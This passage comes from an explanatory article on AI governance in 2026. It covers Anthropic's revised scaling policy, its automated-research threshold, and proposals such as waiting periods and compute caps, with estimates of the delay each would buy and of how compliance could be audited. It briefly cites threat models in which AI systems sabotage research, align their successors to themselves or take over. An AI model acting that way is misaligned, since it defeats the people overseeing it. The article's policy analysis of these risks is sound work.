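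Karnofsky replied that his writing had always presented regulation as the goal and generally discussed escape clauses. The critic who had spoken to the employees largely accepted this about Karnofsky, but not about the company. Nobody at Anthropic had said that the policy applied only if rivals adopted similar ones. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. He guessed that there was some truth in the complaint about careers, but was surprised how few people could say who had promised what and which decisions had depended on it.

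He also pointed out that Anthropic could revise the policy, and that it had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A defender of the old policy added that it had made clear when Anthropic would pause, even if the company might later change those conditions. The first critic answered that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky thought that description unfair, since the revision had taken a year of hard work.

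The year of work shows that the old policy did constrain Anthropic, because a promise with no force would not have taken so much effort to remove. But Anthropic removed it before the burdensome part applied, so the episode is weak support for the 2023 hope that a company would keep such a promise when doing so hurt the company.

### What remains of the promise

An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

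| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, as needed, until it does |
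| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead is the closest it comes to committing to spend that lead on safety. The promise is very hard to trigger because it requires clear evidence of what competitors will soon build, and they keep their strongest models private. If Anthropic is unsure about a rival's progress, it does not have to delay. If it were one month ahead, it would have no duty to spend that month on safety.

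The commitment to match careful competitors fails in a different way. It requires strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are careful, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it. If three companies are within weeks of each other and only two are careful, neither promise to delay applies, although this is roughly the race that worries people most.

Karnofsky describes these commitments as a signal of intentions and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. He opposed a stricter rule, such as pausing whenever Anthropic lacks evidence that its competitors are taking a particular precaution. Anthropic knows so little about its competitors that such a rule could commit it to a sacrifice that nobody thinks is wise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and writes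 that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though he does not specify what evidence would persuade it.

### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. One way to reach it is with a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the pace it would see without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration.

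Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because research also depends on computing power.

Anthropic reworded the threshold in July 2026 to exclude cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but the overall pace of progress stays the same. For example, a company would not cross the threshold if AI only made up for a chip shortage that would otherwise have halved its pace. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without runaway acceleration. The exclusion fits the threshold's purpose, but it also means that a company could depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold.

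Uncertainty about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold grew during the year. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this claim was not adequately supported. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

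METR also studied Anthropic's progress up to October. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate properly.

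On November 10 Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on an expected doubling. That is sensible, since the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time the trend shows up in test results. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had admitted that it had sometimes noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

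Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and publish reports for outside review. The stricter standard, which includes a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals and that even its chief executive could not misuse them, is only a recommendation for the industry. The promise to delay while in the lead probably does not apply either, because it would require clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and everyone else were not close behind.

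The old policy might have had a very different effect, because it tied a dramatic acceleration of AI progress to a security level that Karnofsky thought would take a pause of perhaps years to reach. The definitions have since changed, so nobody can be sure that the old threshold would have been met in November 2026. But Anthropic withdrew its promise less than nine months before announcing the kind of acceleration the promise had covered.

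Anthropic has responded in other ways, including a 14-day wait before it uses new models for certain research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a policy on the speed of development itself, because rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

### Other companies and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their commitments partly conditional on what rivals do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is looser. It states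 that whether Google adopts the safeguards may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's safeguards therefore apply unless a rival gives it a reason to weaken them, while Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has good evidence about its rivals. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to METR's original escape clause because it requires the company that wants to proceed to justify doing so. But OpenAI still decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

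The hope that company practice would become law has partly come true. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's were a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Karnofsky thinks such laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy, and that none comes close to requiring a pause under specified conditions. In his experience, lawmakers care a lot about whether a measure is feasible without slowing the industry, so they find it easier to require what companies already do. No company had yet paused for long, so lawmakers had no working example to copy.

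One commenter on his post objected that the EU already had such a rule. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must reduce them first, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The rule makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are less careful, so on paper it is stricter than Anthropic's current policy.

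But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to judge whether it has met them. To enforce a pause, a regulator would have to challenge that judgement with evidence as ambiguous as Anthropic's. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are tougher, since they would have third parties decide whether a developer's argument for safety was good enough.

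## How much time the 2026 slowdown proposals would buy

In late July 2026, five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic said in a blog post, quoted by Fortune (2026), that some of its senior leaders had signed.

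By August, according to Kahn (2026), OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions. Amodei proposed rules of that kind in his second essay, at the end of November.

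### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei wants a US law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require them to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors do.

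Two further rules would slow development directly. One would let the government block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The other would bar developers from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

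Amodei proposes the waiting period because it is hard to define which uses of AI in AI research should be restricted. AI companies have for years used their models for small research jobs, such as writing code that filters data, and nobody wants to ban that. At the other extreme, recursive self-improvement could run from model to model with no human intervening or understanding the process, which Amodei thinks a company would be reckless to allow. A wait, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, slows the cycle as a whole while leaving the small jobs alone.

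Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. No security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei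 seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. But he expects Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so the episode is weak evidence of what the company would do if slowing down were expensive.

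### Why a wait buys less than its length

A developer that may not use its new model still has the previous one. Suppose the next generation of models needs an amount of research W. Research runs at speed s_old with the previous model and s_new with the new one. Without a wait, the work takes W/s_new. With a wait of length L, the developer completes L × s_old of the work during the wait and does the rest at the higher speed, which takes L + (W − L × s_old)/s_new altogether. The difference between the two is

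delay = L(1 − s_old/s_new)

provided that the next generation is not finished before the wait ends. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait costs 30 days. If it makes research only a quarter faster, the same wait costs 12.

Waits on successive models add up. In an invented example, each generation needs 12 months of work at the original speed. The developer has just trained a model that doubles that speed, and the next two models raise it to four and eight times the original.

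| Speed of research with the newest model | Months to the next generation, no wait | Months to the next generation, two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the original | 6 | 7 |
| 4 times | 3 | 4 |
| 8 times | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 10.5 | 13.5 |

The developer spends six months waiting but finishes only three months later than it otherwise would have. The first generation takes 17% longer and the last takes 67% longer, so the wait slows progress most when progress is fastest, which is the effect one would want from such a measure. But with a four-month wait, the developer could finish the last generation in three months using the older model alone, so a longer wait would not delay that generation any further.

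### The published estimates

Real research does not come in three neat generations. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates the waiting period with the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland reports the Project's own results for two earlier milestones. The first is when AI matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and the second is when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

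| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
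| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but they come from the same family of models, so any mistake in those models would affect both. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. His figures for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. If only one company adopted a wait, that company would be delayed, but the frontier would slow only to the extent that its rivals were behind or chose to wait too.

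The starting forecast is even less certain than the delays. The AI Futures Project's median date for the white-collar milestone is July 2027. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the project's model in which AI is slower to learn to judge whether a gain on a research metric will have real value. This skill is hard to train because nobody can check such judgements quickly. The variant puts the milestone in February 2029, or in June 2027 if the skill improves as fast as in the original model. One assumption that nobody can yet test therefore shifts the forecast by 20 months, several times as much as a 90-day wait does.

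Lifland's result for the pretraining delay and Amodei's "very substantial" seem to conflict because they describe different things. Amodei has in mind Anthropic's position against its competitors, where six weeks matters. Lifland estimates how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold, so the run starts late but benefits from those improvements. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay in dangerous capabilities.

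Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not buy the extra year or two he had hoped for in September. On their figures, each day of a 60-day wait adds 2.1 days of delay, for a total of about a third of a year. At that rate, a full year of delay would take a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, since each day of a 14-day wait adds 2.6 days and the return seems to fall as waits lengthen. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested letting companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Amodei's law would allow an agency to require a wait that long, but he has not proposed one.

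A wait also gives people time to test a model before it helps build the next one, and a long wait postpones the day when AI systems can sabotage research or align their successors to themselves. Two weeks may be too short for such testing. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests starting at 10 days and rising to perhaps 90, because some faults appear only when models work in large groups, take on long tasks or build up memories.

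### Capping research instead

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody works out a good one beforehand. Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, offer the most detailed alternative to Amodei's wait in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would allow a company to use at most 15% of its computing power to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027.

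In their illustration, a company that is not pacing spends 66% of its computing power on capabilities and 19% on serving customers. If it cuts the capabilities share to 20%, slightly looser than the cap they propose, the share for customers rises to 51%. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, and much less goes to safety. This makes the rule cheaper for companies, because they can sell the computing power they are not allowed to use for capabilities research.

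Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15% cap would delay the intelligence explosion, the runaway acceleration they expect from recursive self-improvement, by a year. That is far longer than any of the waits would delay it, and is at the lower end of what Amodei hopes for. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

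At first, the cap slows research much more than a 60-day wait does. If the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a company that cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 66% to 15% keeps about 48% of its research speed. A 60-day wait has no effect until a new model is ready, and then it slows research only by the amount that model would have helped.

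However, the cap weakens over time because it limits a share of computing power, not an amount. In the AI Futures Project's model, computing power grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, within a year and a half, 15% of a company's computing power would be more than 66% was at the start. The company would still be slower than it would have been without the cap, but it would be doing as much research as before, with better models. A waiting period, by contrast, slows a company more over time, because each new model adds more speed.

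This may be why *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) recommends combining the two if politics allows. According to the post, caps are about as good as waits or slightly better, and supporters should push for whichever is clearly more feasible. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal use of new models, mostly as part of a system in which companies must first show that the risk is acceptable.

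The main dispute is over that system, in which the pace depends on proof of safety. Amodei's proposed power to block models above a threshold works this way. The system is attractive because a company could move quickly where it had good evidence of safety and would have to slow down where it did not. The company would also have a reason to choose a safer training method even if it were ten times less efficient. Lifland and colleagues agree that a risk limit enforced by outside assessors is probably ideal. Their example is a maximum existential risk of 1% a month, which would still permit about 11% over a year.

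But nobody can yet measure such a risk well enough to tell 1% from 5%, and Anthropic's trouble judging its own thresholds suggests that assessors would struggle too. The AI Futures Project therefore opposes relying on proof of safety now. An auditor can measure computing power or check a date without deciding whether a model is safe. Lifland nonetheless supports giving the government the power to block models, arguing that bad official judgements are better than leaving the judgement to companies.

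Gan's model lends some support to fixing shares early. Among the constant-share rules he tested, committing to a share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be makes the outcome only slightly worse. The exception is safety work that also makes models more capable, and auditors of a cap would have to identify that kind of work.

### Checking that companies comply

Any of these rules would fail if a company could obey it on only some of its computers. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job its chips run, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify the figures. The company would also pick about 30 projects at random from those it had classed as not advancing capabilities and describe them in the report, so that outsiders could check whether the company had labeled them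 honestly.

In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company could rent chips elsewhere or describe capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company under a 15% cap could secretly use 21%. On the square-root assumption, this would make its research 18% faster, which would weaken the rule but not defeat it.

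Waiting periods need their own checks. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. To stop a company from avoiding the rule through many small updates, the auditor would compare each new version with the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release a single version early, for instance to fight a model already doing damage.

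An audit also needs someone who can punish a company that fails it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision because bank supervisors are effective only when backed by the threat of serious government penalties. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can report a problem but cannot fine the company or stop a training run. Amodei's proposed law would supply that power. Until it exists, Dean and Larsen suggest that companies put their figures in the safety documents that California's SB-53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures, where misreporting carries real liability.

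### Antitrust and Washington

Antitrust law has already become an obstacle to a joint slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

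The suit may fail, but it makes coordination riskier for companies that would need to discuss exactly how long to wait or how large a cap to set. A company runs much less of that risk if it acts alone, as Anthropic did with its 14 days, or if it is obeying a law, because it hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. Antitrust risk therefore strengthens the case for having government set the pace.

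Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require this immediately, with almost no preparation. They also expect a domestic slowdown to slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The effect on China matters especially for the compute cap, because Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A year's delay could use up all of it unless China slowed too or the American advantage in computing power made up the difference.

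The White House has so far been unwilling to impose a slowdown. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours, and that President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" two days later. Trump's position has softened since. A White House accord now advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and in early November Reuters quoted the president as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". His adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported.

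Congress may be more receptive after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, though the president could veto what it passes. A federal law could also weaken regulation if it replaced stricter state laws. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, although he thinks Anthropic's safety standard is far too low.

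The longer Washington debates these rules, the less time any of them would buy. The estimates for the cap and the longer wait all assume a start in January 2027, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to do nearly all white-collar work by about July of that year. On that forecast, a waiting period that became law next summer would have hardly any generations of models left to slow before that milestone. On ronbodkin's forecast, the milestone would still be more than a year and a half away.
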